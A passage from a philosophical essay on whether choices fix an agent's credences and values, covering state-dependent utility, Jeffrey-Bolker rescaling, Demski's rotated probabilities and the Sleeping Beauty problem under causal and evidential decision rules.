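Machine B follows the multiplicative rule for powers of 10. A ticket on heads bought at price q brings 1 − q if the coin lands heads and −q if it lands tails. Under the rule, the ticket's value is machine B's number for heads raised to the power 1 − q, times its number for tails raised to the power −q. The two numbers multiply to 10, so this equals the number for heads divided by 10^q. Declining has the value 1, so the machine should buy when its number for heads is greater than 10^q, which is the comparison it makes.

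A constructivist concludes that the machines have the same credence because they have the same preferences. A structural realist agrees, but because both machines have inner states that cause their purchases, and one function translates machine A's fraction into machine B's number after every run of tosses. Machine B never multiplies a credence by a utility, but that doesn't matter. Elliott points out in a draft that multiplying and adding is only one way for an agent's preferences to come to fit expected utility.

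Numerical and scalar realists would find a difference only if they took the stored number to be the credence itself. Machine A would then have a credence of 0.667 and machine B one of 4.64, and the ratio between the two numbers would vary from one run of tosses to another. But this assumption is hard to defend, because by the same standard machine A, which has only its two counts until an offer comes in, would have no single credence between offers.

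What a machine stores could matter in another way. A machine C could store the square root of machine A's fraction. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, A's fraction is about 0.667, so C stores about 0.816. When offered a ticket, C squares its number and compares the result with the price, so it buys exactly the tickets that A buys. We can describe C as having a credence of 0.667 in an unusual notation, or as having a credence of 0.816 and a cautious attitude to risk.

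Suppose machine C keeps the exponent 2 in a register. If a run of losses would change the exponent to 3, machine C would then decline tickets that machine A buys, so the two machines would have different input-output functions. If no input would ever change the exponent, a structural realist can still ask whether the register is a separate cause of machine C's choices, and an engineer could find out by opening the case and altering the register. If machines with the same input-output function must have the same beliefs and values, the engineer would learn only how machine C realises its credence, unless altering the register counts as an input.

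## The same choices from different beliefs and different values

Expected utility multiplies credences by utilities, so a lower credence and a higher utility can give the same product. In the rewritings of the weather tickets, the agent's utilities stayed the same, and a new formula or an attitude to risk offset the new credences. Different values can also offset different beliefs while the ordinary formula stays the same.

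### Two workers and one factory

Anna and Ben work at a factory that may close next year. Anna's credence that it will close is 0.5. She has savings, so a pound is worth 1 unit of utility to her whether the factory closes or not. Ben's credence is only 0.2, but he would have little to live on without his job, so a pound is worth 2.5 units to him if the factory closes and 0.625 if it stays open. Ben's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the worth of an outcome to him depends on the state of the world in which he gets it.

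Suppose each of them can choose between a ticket that pays £10 if the factory closes and one that pays £8 if it stays open.

| | Credence in closure | Worth of £1 if it closes | Worth of £1 if it stays open | £10 on closure | £8 on staying open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 5 | 4 |

Both choose the ticket on closure, and they will agree about every other bet too, because 0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 both equal 0.5.

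The same method works for any number of states and any utility function. If an agent has credences p₁, p₂ and so on, and a utility function u that is the same in every state, we can replace the credences with any others q₁, q₂ and so on, as long as none of them is zero where the original isn't, and multiply u in each state by p/q for that state. Since q × (p/q) × u = p × u, every option keeps its expected utility. The new credences can even rank the states differently, as with Anna, who thinks closure and survival equally likely, and Ben, who thinks survival four times as likely as closure.

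This argument usually targets a representation theorem that the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954. The theorem derives credences and utilities from choices between acts, treated as functions from states to outcomes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that these credences are unique only if we first decide which outcomes have the same worth in every state, though textbooks usually describe them as unique. Baccelli explains their point with two currencies in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

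Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a trade deal fails and two dollars if it succeeds. An agent is indifferent between $100 if the deal fails and $100 if it succeeds. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence in failure is 1/2. She is also indifferent between €200 if the deal fails and €100 if it succeeds, because each would be worth $200. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her either way, which fits her bets equally well, her credence in failure is 1/3.

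Savage did include conditions meant to exclude state-dependent utility. They require, roughly, that an agent who prefers one outcome to another in one state also prefers it in the others. This excludes somebody who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses only if it rains, but not Ben, who prefers more money to less whatever happens to the factory. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, concluded that the uniqueness of the credences "is predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent".

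Ramsey's method relies on a similar assumption. The agent's indifference between the two opposite gambles on N, with sun and snow as the prizes, could result from a credence of 1/3 in N instead of 1/2 if the difference between sun and snow mattered twice as much when N was true. Baccelli objects that the agent's choices can't rule this out, so Ramsey has to assume that it isn't the case.

Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could assign the same credences to every agent who satisfies Savage's conditions, for instance by treating all states as equally likely, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their values. We can't even tell from an agent's choices which states they regard as impossible. Someone who would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after a nuclear war may be certain that there will be no war, or may think that money would be worthless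 afterwards.

Bets reveal more about values than about beliefs, as Baccelli also points out. If a second thousand pounds is worth half as much to Anna as the first, it is worth half as much to Ben too, whether the factory closes or stays open. The only thing bets don't show about their values is how much money is worth to each of them if the factory closes compared with if it stays open. Most decision theorists don't need this comparison unless they also want to measure credences.

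### Evidence moves both agents in step

An input-output function covers every sequence of inputs, so a functionalist will want to know what Anna and Ben would do after learning something new. Suppose the factory cancels an order for new machines. Both workers think this had a probability of 0.9 if the factory will close and 0.3 if it will stay open. To update by Bayes' rule, they each multiply their credence in each outcome by the corresponding probability, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

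Anna gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Ben gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which rescale to about 0.43 and 0.57. Anna now thinks closure likely, while Ben still thinks it less likely than not. But their bets depend on how much each pound contributes to expected utility. For Anna, a pound paid on closure contributes 0.75 and a pound paid on survival contributes 0.25. For Ben, the figures are 0.43 × 2.5, or about 1.07, and 0.57 × 0.625, or about 0.36. The ratio is 3 to 1 for both, so Anna and Ben still make the same bets.

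This holds for any evidence. Let L be the probability of the evidence in a given state. After the update, Anna's credence in that state is pL divided by a constant, and Ben's is qL divided by another constant. Ben's utility in that state is p/q times Anna's, so multiplying it by his credence cancels the q and gives pL times Anna's utility, divided by his constant. All of Ben's expected utilities are therefore the same positive multiple of Anna's, about 1.43 in this example, and their preferences still match. The same argument applies to each further piece of evidence.

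Anna's odds on closure rose from 1:1 to 3:1, and Ben's rose from 1:4 to 3:4. An observer can tell from their bets that the evidence tripled the odds, but not what the odds were at the start.

Seeing which evidence they would pay for would not help either. "Pay £1 to see the order book, then bet on closure if the order is gone" is itself an option with a particular payment in each state, and Anna and Ben give it the same expected utility.

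### When the agent can influence the outcome

Anna and Ben have so far bet on an event they cannot affect. They would differ over options that let them change how likely the event is. The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that we can recover an agent's credences if the agent can make some states more or less likely, a situation that decision theorists call moral hazard.

Suppose Anna could lobby the owners without giving anything up, and that lobbying would reduce her credence in closure from 0.5 to 0.2. To match her bets after lobbying while keeping his multipliers of 2.5 and 0.625, Ben would need credences of 0.2/2.5 = 0.08 and 0.8/0.625 = 1.28. These add up to 1.36, so they can't be credences. If we divided both by 1.36, Ben would make the same bets as Anna once they had both lobbied. But every option that includes lobbying would then be worth less to him relative to options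 that don't, and he would sometimes refuse to lobby when Anna would agree.

Baccelli proves more generally that if the agent's influence produces as many independent sets of credences as there are states, no rival description with state-dependent utilities fits the agent's choices. The proof assumes that a multiplier depends only on the state, not on the option chosen. Without that assumption, we could give Ben a separate pair of multipliers for the options that include lobbying, and a rival description would again fit his choices.

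Many authors, including Drèze, thought that moral hazard was the only solution. Baccelli disagrees, because some agents use different credences for different options even though they have no influence over events. Suppose an agent can't decide between credences of 0.5 and 0.2 in closure, and cautiously values each bet using whichever credence gives the lower result. The agent then values £10 on closure at 0.2 × 10 = 2 and £8 on staying open at 0.5 × 8 = 4. Because the two bets are valued with different sets of credences, one pair of multipliers cannot make up for a change in both sets, just as with lobbying.

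This offers limited help to anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from choices. The method works for some agents who depart from expected utility theory but fails for agents who follow it, and many philosophers regard that theory as the standard of rational choice. It is also unclear whether the cautious agent's pair of credences represents only its beliefs or also its dislike of uncertainty. Baccelli calls it "an admission of failure" that the answer depends on the form and content of the beliefs.

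### Preferences about news

Savage's agents choose between bets, and nobody asks Ben whether he would like the factory to close. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision*, does include such preferences. An agent in this theory ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true, and actions are simply propositions that the agent can make true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, states the central rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

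V(A or B) = V(A) · P(A given A or B) + V(B) · P(B given A or B),

where V is value and P is credence. The value of "A or B" is therefore an average of the values of A and B, weighted by how likely each is if one of them is true. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay by the researcher Abram Demski, emphasises that the agent never has to evaluate complete descriptions of the world. It needs a value only for each proposition it can think about.

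We can distinguish Anna from Ben by their preferences about news. If Anna has £10 whatever happens, she doesn't care whether the factory closes. On the numbers above, £10 is worth 25 to Ben if it closes and 6.25 if it doesn't, so he ought to hope for closure. We could make Ben more realistic by subtracting 18.75 from his utilities if the factory closes, to represent the loss of his job. This doesn't change his bets, and it makes him indifferent at £10. But £20 is then worth 31.25 to him if the factory closes and 12.5 if it doesn't. No such constant makes him indifferent at every sum, as Anna is.

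But Jeffrey's theory leaves a different freedom. Suppose an employee is waiting for a letter that will promote her, keep her in her present job or dismiss her. Her credence in each is 1/3, and the values are 1, 0 and −1. We can replace P and V with

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

where a, b, c and d are any four numbers that meet these conditions:

1. ad − bc is greater than 0.
2. cV + d is greater than 0 for every proposition that has a credence above 0.
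3. cV + d equals 1 for a proposition that is true whatever happens, so that the new credences add up to 1.

With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, cV + d is 1.5 for promotion, 1 for no change and 0.5 for dismissal. The new credences are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the new values are 2/3, 0 and −2. The rewritten employee is more hopeful than the original, but she cares less about promotion and dreads dismissal more. The two nevertheless rank every piece of news in the same order:

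| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Promotion or no change | 2/3 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.4 |
| No change | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Promotion or dismissal | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No change or dismissal | 2/3 | −0.5 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Dismissal | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

The order stays the same because, under the first two conditions, V′ always rises when V does. Jeffrey's averaging rule also still holds. To show this, we can write Q for P × V. If two propositions exclude each other, the P of "one or the other" is the sum of their P's, and its Q is the sum of their Q's. P′ is cQ + dP, and P′ × V′ is aQ + bP. Both are sums of fixed multiples of P and Q, so they add up in the same way, and V′ is an average weighted by P′, as the rule requires.

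The original and rewritten descriptions of the employee still give her the same preferences after she learns something. After learning E, she values a proposition A as she previously valued "A and E", and V and V′ rank all propositions of that form alike because they rank all propositions alike. For example, if she learns that the letter doesn't dismiss her, her credence in promotion becomes 1/2 on the original description and 3/5 on the rewritten one, but her preferences are the same on both.

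How far we can tilt the credences depends on how extreme the values are. In the employee's case d must be 1, and the second condition then requires c to lie between −1 and 1. If she also considered an outcome with a value of −10, and the average remained 0, c would have to be less than 0.1. An outcome with a value of −1,000 would lower the limit to 0.001. If there are propositions with arbitrarily high and low values, c must be 0, because any positive c would make cV + d negative for a bad enough outcome, and any negative c would do so for a good enough one. With c = 0 the credences can't change at all, and we can change only the zero and unit of value.

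If the employee's values were unbounded, she would therefore have a definite credence in being promoted. But it is odd that her credence in something so ordinary should be definite only if there is no limit to how good or bad other things could be for her. Nothing she did in the office would show whether there was such a limit.

Richer preferences can remove the freedom in another way. Bradley's *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* proves that if agents also rank conditionals, such as "if the letter promotes me, I will move house", and do so rationally, their preferences fix exactly one set of credences. These credences satisfy Adams' thesis that the probability of a conditional is the probability of its second part given its first. The theorem applies only to agents with such preferences, and somebody who rejects Adams' thesis has less reason to accept the result.

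### Demski's rotated travellers

Abram Demski presents the transformation geometrically in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*. He credits the idea to Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, to a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov, and to Scott Garrabrant, who worked out the geometry. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its value. The arrow's slope is therefore the proposition's value. We combine two mutually exclusive propositions by laying their arrows end to end. If we rotate all the arrows together, both coordinates change, but the order of the slopes stays the same as long as every arrow still points to the right.

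In his example, a traveller must take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path has value 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the left path has value −0.5 and the right path 0.5. She also considers herself equally likely to go left or right, whichever world she is in. Going left is worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25, so she goes left.

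If we now rotate the arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees, going left is worth about 0.97 and going right about 0.29, so she still goes left. But her beliefs are odd, because her choice of path is now evidence about which world she is in. If she goes left, she is about 75% confident that she is in Right World, and if she goes right, she is about 69% confident that she is in Left World.

In the comments, Demski accepts that this correlation is weird but regards it as a counterintuitive consequence of Jeffrey's and Bolker's axioms, not a misuse of them. Axioms such as Savage's make the rotation impossible, but he thinks choosing them would be cheating. Even under such axioms, a change in credences could still be offset by a change in state-dependent utilities, as Anna and Ben show.

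He later explained that he wanted to show that an agent can have an expected value for everything it considers without having a utility function whose expectations are those values, and that there is some "wiggle room" between probability and preference when we describe real situations. He said he did not mean that we should model agents with arrows.

Another commenter compares the rotation with the risk-neutral probabilities that traders use to price financial contracts. Suppose a contract that pays £100 in a market crash costs £5, although the probability of a crash is only 2%. We can explain the price by saying that investors value money 2.5 times as much in a crash. Traders get the same price by treating the probability of a crash as 5% and valuing money equally in every state. They know the 5% isn't a forecast only because they have information about crashes besides the price.

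### Ways of choosing one description

The simplest solution is to stipulate that utility doesn't depend on the state. This may be harmless for small bets on coin tosses. But if somebody with no family would pay nothing for life insurance, and we assume that money is worth as much to them dead as alive, we must conclude that they are certain they will survive. In the trade deal case, we also get a different credence depending on whether we stipulate that dollars or euros have a constant worth.

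We could also ask people what they believe. Ben would say 20% and Anna 50%. Many economists exclude such answers because they want to infer beliefs from choices alone, and paying people for accurate answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ben announces a probability r of closure and receives 1 − (1 − r)² pounds if the factory closes and 1 − r² pounds if it doesn't. Anna would do best by announcing her true credence, 0.5. Ben would also do best by announcing 0.5, because in each state a pound adds as much to his expected utility as to hers. He would announce his true credence, 0.2, only if he cared more about honesty than about the money. The statistician Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that probability might have to rest on "unsubstantiated verbal reports". In a 2017 article, Baccelli argued that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

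Functionalists don't have to share the economists' restriction, because speech is also behaviour. If Anna and Ben would give different answers, they have different input-output functions and are not a counterexample to the view that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs. The problem remains for agents that cannot speak, such as the coin bettor, and for people whose answers would also match on every question.

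A third approach requires credences to fit the evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both know that half of all factories in this position close. Anna's credence of 0.5 fits that record, but Ben's 0.2 is too low. If he corrected it, he would no longer bet as she does, because their bets match only when his odds on closure are a quarter of hers.

The same requirement can favour a description with state-dependent utility. Suppose Carl will pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the factory closes, but only up to 20p after learning that an aunt has left him a fortune. On one description, his credence in closure is 0.2 throughout, but without the inheritance money would be worth four times as much to him if he lost his job. On the other, money is worth the same to him whether or not the factory closes, but he treats the inheritance as evidence that the factory will stay open. Both descriptions fit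 his bets, but the second attributes an absurd belief to him.

A similar standard rules out Demski's rotation. If we require that the traveller not treat her choice of path as evidence about the world, only c = 0 is allowed in his example, and that restores her original credences.

Still, standards of evidence may not decide between credences of 0.2 and 0.25 in an unusual event with no track record. Some people do hold absurd beliefs, and a rule that always prefers the sensible description will misdescribe them. Functionalists who add such a standard, or a principle of charity, to the theory that defines belief no longer rely on behaviour alone.

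The remaining option is to accept that only the combination of belief and value is real. Baccelli, following Nau, notes that an agent's choices fix the product of credence and utility in each state, up to the choice of zero and unit. This option fits the view that beliefs and values differ only where behaviour differs, because it leaves no fact about whether Anna and Ben disagree about the factory or about money. But in ordinary life we rely on the distinction. If Ben wants help, we need to know whether to show him the company's accounts or arrange an income for him in case he loses his job.

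### Elliott on the difference between Anna and Ben

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott counts two such agents as psychologically different, although he accepts powers of 10 as another notation for credences. His test is that a change of notation must turn each old number into a single new number. Converting Anna's utilities fails this test, because her utility of 10 for £10 would have to become 25 if the factory closes and 6.25 if it stays open.

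Elliott also compares the theories behind the two descriptions. Suppose someone most prefers having an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it is sunny, least prefers the reverse, and is indifferent between always having the umbrella and always having the sunglasses. A theory with state-dependent utilities can represent these preferences. Ordinary expected utility theory can't, because indifference between the two constant options would require the umbrella and the sunglasses to have the same utility, which would make all four options equally good. Elliott therefore identifies ordinary agents such as Anna, but not Ben, with the special case of the state-dependent theory in which utility is the same in every state.

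This verdict depends on Elliott's realism about credences. A machine could store Ben's credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in one register and his multipliers of 2.5 and 0.625 in another, so that news about the factory changes only the first register. A realist has good reason to call the numbers in the first register the machine's credences and to say that they match Ben's, not Anna's.

But a simpler machine could store only the two products, 0.5 and 0.5, and multiply them by 0.9 and 0.3 when it received news of the cancelled order. The results, 0.45 and 0.15, are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the machine would make the same bets as Anna and Ben. Its numbers match both Anna's credences and the products of Ben's credences and multipliers. Since the machine doesn't store beliefs separately from values, inspecting its parts would not show which of the two it resembles.

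## The same bets from different beliefs and different decision rules in Sleeping Beauty

Anna and Ben bet alike because Ben's values make up for his lower credence in closure. Agents with different credences can also bet alike if they have different decision rules. The standard example comes from a puzzle in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000).

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

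Halfers answer 1/2 because they think Beauty learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Thirders give equal credence to it being Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails.

### The causal and evidential rules

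Philosophers disagree about how to treat a choice that is evidence for something it doesn't cause. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes two clones who each decide whether to open a box. Each clone does better by opening her box, whatever the other does. But if both open them, each can expect to lose $10, and if neither does, each gets nothing. Each clone is confident that the other will choose as she does.

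An agent with the evidential rule chooses the option that would be the best news, so she leaves her box closed. An agent with the causal rule considers only what her choice would bring about. She can't affect what her clone does, so she opens the box. As formulas, the two rules are

Evidential value of A = Cr(K₁ given A) · V(K₁ and A) + … + Cr(Kₙ given A) · V(Kₙ and A)

Causal value of A = Cr(K₁) · V(K₁ and A) + … + Cr(Kₙ) · V(Kₙ and A)

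where K₁ to Kₙ are the possible states of whatever matters to the outcome but doesn't causally depend on the choice, such as how a coin landed or what the other clone does. The rules differ only when choosing A would change the agent's credence in one of these states.

### A bet at every waking

Beauty is in a similar position to the clones. Suppose someone offers her a bet each time she wakes, which loses her y if the coin landed heads and wins her x if it landed tails. If she wakes twice, she has the same information and reasons the same way both times, so she can be sure she will accept both bets or neither.

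Suppose she is a thirder who uses the causal rule. Her choice now has no causal effect on what she does at any other waking, so she considers only the present bet. Its expected gain is (2/3)x − (1/3)y, so she accepts when 2x is greater than y.

Now suppose she is a halfer with the evidential rule. If she accepts now, she learns that she accepts at both wakings if the coin landed tails, which would win her 2x in total. Her expected gain is (1/2)2x − (1/2)y, so she too accepts when 2x is greater than y. The thirder counts the second waking in her credence and the halfer counts it in her winnings. The other two combinations give different results:

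| Credence in heads | Decision rule | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Causal | (2/3)x − (1/3)y | 2x > y |
| 1/2 | Evidential | (1/2)2x − (1/2)y | 2x > y |
| 1/2 | Causal | (1/2)x − (1/2)y | x > y |
| 1/3 | Evidential | (2/3)2x − (1/3)y | 4x > y |

If x is £2 and y is £3, everyone accepts except the causal halfer. If y is £5 instead, only the evidential thirder accepts. On Sunday, a policy of always accepting has an expected gain of (1/2)2x − (1/2)y, so the causal thirder and the evidential halfer accept exactly the bets that Beauty would have wanted to accept when she went to sleep.

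Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proved that the match is general. (The relevant chapter of this doctoral thesis became the 2010 paper "Putting a Value on Beauty".) Suppose that in a possible world W Beauty would wake n times with the same information and win X each time, where X is negative for a loss. Let Cr(W) be her credence in W before she takes the number of wakings into account. Both agents accept a bet exactly when the sum of n · Cr(W) · X over all possible worlds is greater than zero. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way whenever she has the same information, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin, and that the bets have no side effects.

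Briggs used this result to show which combinations are safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had published one against halfers in 2004. In it, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At every waking, he offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she accepts everything, she loses 5 on heads (10 − 15) and 5 on tails (15 − 20). A causal halfer considers each bet fair, so she would accept them all for a tiny bonus. But an evidential halfer refuses the waking bet, because she expects to lose 20 if the coin landed tails.

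Briggs constructed a similar Dutch book against evidential thirders, and proved that no Dutch book works against causal thirders or evidential halfers. Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2011) notes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that we can't deduce either Beauty's credence or her decision rule from her actions, because the two combinations usually lead to the same decisions. His own theory specifies what she should do without giving her any credence on waking. It uses the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, her utility function, and the fact that her decisions at the two wakings must be the same. Beauty chooses the decision that would have the best expected result if she made it every time. Armstrong presents this as a version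 of functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of a whole decision procedure instead of a single act.

Suppose a machine offers Beauty a coupon at every waking that costs £q and pays £1 on tails. Always buying has an expected total profit of (1/2) · 2(1 − q) − (1/2)q, or 1 − 1.5q, so if she wants the largest total profit, she buys at any price below about 67p. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both buy at those prices.

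But suppose she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, because they won't remember each other, and cares about their average profit. Buying is then worth (1/2)(1 − q) − (1/2)q, or 0.5 − q, so she buys only below 50p, as a causal halfer would. If she includes one other person in the average, her limit rises to about 57p, or about 66p with a hundred others.

A limit of 50p could therefore come from a credence of 1/2 and the causal rule, or from a concern for averages in an agent that has no credence on waking. Armstrong points out that we could also rewrite his theory to give Beauty various probabilities on waking, and infers that "no probability assignment is fundamental". The theory still relies on a credence of 1/2 in heads, as seen from outside the experiment, but it doesn't need the credence on waking that halfers and thirders argue about.

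Armstrong also anticipates an objection from causal decision theorists, who may think that linking the two decisions tacitly assumes the evidential rule. He replies that even they would want their future copies to link their decisions this way. That is a good reason to set up such a link on Sunday, but it may not persuade a causal decision theorist who has already woken up and can affect only one bet.

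### Telling Beauty that it is Monday

In all these cases Beauty gets the same offer at every waking and never learns what day it is. Suppose instead that the researchers tell her it is Monday and offer her a bet that they won't repeat on Tuesday. Her choice is no longer evidence about a second bet, so the causal and evidential rules agree, and any difference in behaviour comes from her credence.

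On waking, a thirder has a credence of 1/3 in Monday after heads and 1/3 in Monday after tails, so when she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 1/2. David Lewis, a halfer, thought Beauty's credence on waking should be 1/2 in Monday after heads, 1/4 in Monday after tails and 1/4 in Tuesday after tails. When she rules out Tuesday, her credence in heads becomes (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. Other halfers, called double halfers, think it should stay at 1/2, because it could be Monday after either heads or tails.

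| | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday | Accepts the single bet when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | x > y |
| Halfer of Lewis's kind | 1/2 | 2/3 | x > 2y |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | x > y |

A bookmaker can exploit Lewis's kind of halfer, whichever decision rule she uses. On Sunday, he offers her a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Once she knows it is Monday, he offers one that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She regards both as fair, but together they lose her 5 however the coin lands. A double halfer would refuse the second bet.

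This test works only if Beauty learns what day it is before she bets. Suppose she bets without knowing the day, but the bet counts only if it is Monday. An evidential halfer of Lewis's kind expects to win x in total if the coin landed tails and lose y if it landed heads, so she accepts when x is greater than y. A causal thirder accepts under the same condition. A researcher who varied only the bets, without varying what Beauty knew, could therefore miss the difference between them.

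An evidential double halfer and a causal thirder treat the Monday bet alike but act differently in other situations. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) describes a game without a coin. Beauty wakes on three days, forgets each waking, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Halfers and thirders agree that each day has a credence of 1/3. If Beauty assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button that is. She therefore always presses Right under the causal rule and gets $100, while under the evidential rule she always presses Left and gets $200.

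Simple bets can also separate them if the wakings look different. In another 2015 paper, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer has Beauty always wake on both days. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black, and a second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders therefore both assign credence 2/3 to the second coin having landed on "opposite".

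In every white or black room, someone offers her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". With the causal rule, she values the ticket at (2/3) × 33 = 22 and refuses. With the evidential rule, she reasons that if she buys in a white room, she would also buy in a black one, since the situations are symmetrical. She then sees a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 from two tickets and a 1/3 chance of losing 24 on one, so she buys for an expected gain of 4. Conitzer shows that a further bet on Sunday turns this into a guaranteed loss. Briggs's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

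So calling two agents behaviourally equivalent means little unless we specify the inputs. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer make the same choices when all the wakings are indistinguishable and each bet pays independently of the others. But their input-output functions differ, because their choices would differ if someone told them the day or painted the room, so they are not a counterexample to the view that beliefs differ only where behaviour differs.

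### Evidence and accuracy

Many philosophers would object to inferring credences from bets, because a credence should fit the evidence and be as accurate as possible, and an agent can bet well with a bad one. Conitzer gives an example by adding a biased coin to the three-day game. The coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, in which case the original payments apply. If it lands tails, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. With the correct credence in heads and the causal rule, she always presses Right and earns $99 on average. If her credence in heads were 1%, she would always press Left and earn $201 on average, but nobody would conclude that 1% was the right credence.

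Some arguments about Beauty's evidence don't mention bets. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty has dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is 1/2. When she wakes, she learns that the researchers have woken her today. Ackermans argues, from principles that Lewisian halfers accept, that her credence should then fall below 1/2.

Briggs discusses a case that causes trouble for double halfers. A die determines whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Before she sleeps, there are four equally likely combinations of coin and colour order. If she wakes and sees red paper, she can rule out the combination of heads and blue on Monday, and only one of the remaining three includes heads. A double halfer who follows Briggs's rule for halfers now has a credence of 1/3 in heads, although the colour of the paper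 seems irrelevant to the coin. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/3 with or without the paper.

Accuracy is less help in choosing between halfers and thirders. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Beauty's credence in heads is c, her score at each waking is (1 − c)² after heads and c² after tails. The expected total over all her wakings is (1/2)(1 − c)² + (1/2) · 2c², which is lowest when c is 1/3. If we instead average the scores within each experiment, the expected score is (1/2)(1 − c)² + (1/2)c², which is lowest when c is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should use the total and evidential decision theorists the average, so accuracy again pairs causal decision theory with a credence of 1/3 and evidential decision theory with a credence of 1/2.

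Functionalists can accept all these arguments as arguments about which credence Beauty *should* have, but what makes it true that she *does* have a credence of 1/3 is a separate question. If part of the answer is how she responds to evidence, then news about the day, coloured paper and waking from a dream are all inputs, and her later choices and answers are outputs. Two agents who respond differently to evidence will then differ somewhere in their input-output functions, even if they make the same bets at every ordinary waking.

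Paying Beauty to announce her credence would not always reveal the difference, just as it wouldn't with Anna and Ben. If the researchers pay her at every waking for her announced credence in heads, using the formula from Ben's case, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer both do best by announcing 1/3. If they halve each payment after tails, so that the two wakings together count as much as the one waking after heads, both do best by announcing 1/2. The researchers could still learn which she is by asking for her credence without payment, if she answers honestly.

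The hard case is an agent whose only inputs are repeated bets. Suppose a machine receives x, y and the number n of wakings after tails, and accepts the bet when nx is greater than y. We can describe it as a causal thirder with a credence of 1/(n + 1) in heads or as an evidential halfer with a credence of 1/2. By Elliott's test, these are not two notations for one credence, because a translation would have to turn the halfer's 1/2 into 1/3 when n is 2 and into 1/5 when n is 4. A functionalist will still say that there is no fact about which description is correct, since both predict the same behaviour for every input. The functionalist must then also accept that there is no fact about whether the machine's credence on waking fits its evidence, although thirders and halfers both think that one of the two credences would be a mistake.

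## When two systems run the same decision algorithm

The rival descriptions so far have differed in credences, utilities or decision rules. Two systems can share all three and still reach their choices by different steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different steps.

Suppose we want to put the list 3 1 4 2 in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, so the sorted part starts as 3, then becomes 1 3, then 1 3 4, and finally 1 2 3 4. Mergesort first sorts small groups, here into 1 3 and 2 4, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both algorithms give the same output for every list, but insertion sort can take 499,500 comparisons to sort a thousand numbers, whereas mergesort never takes more than 9,000.

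Computer scientists distinguish functions, algorithms and programs. The sorting function pairs every list with its sorted version. A program is a text in a particular programming language. An algorithm is more abstract than a program but more specific than a function. If somebody rewrites mergesort in another language, most people would say they have written a new program but not invented a new algorithm.

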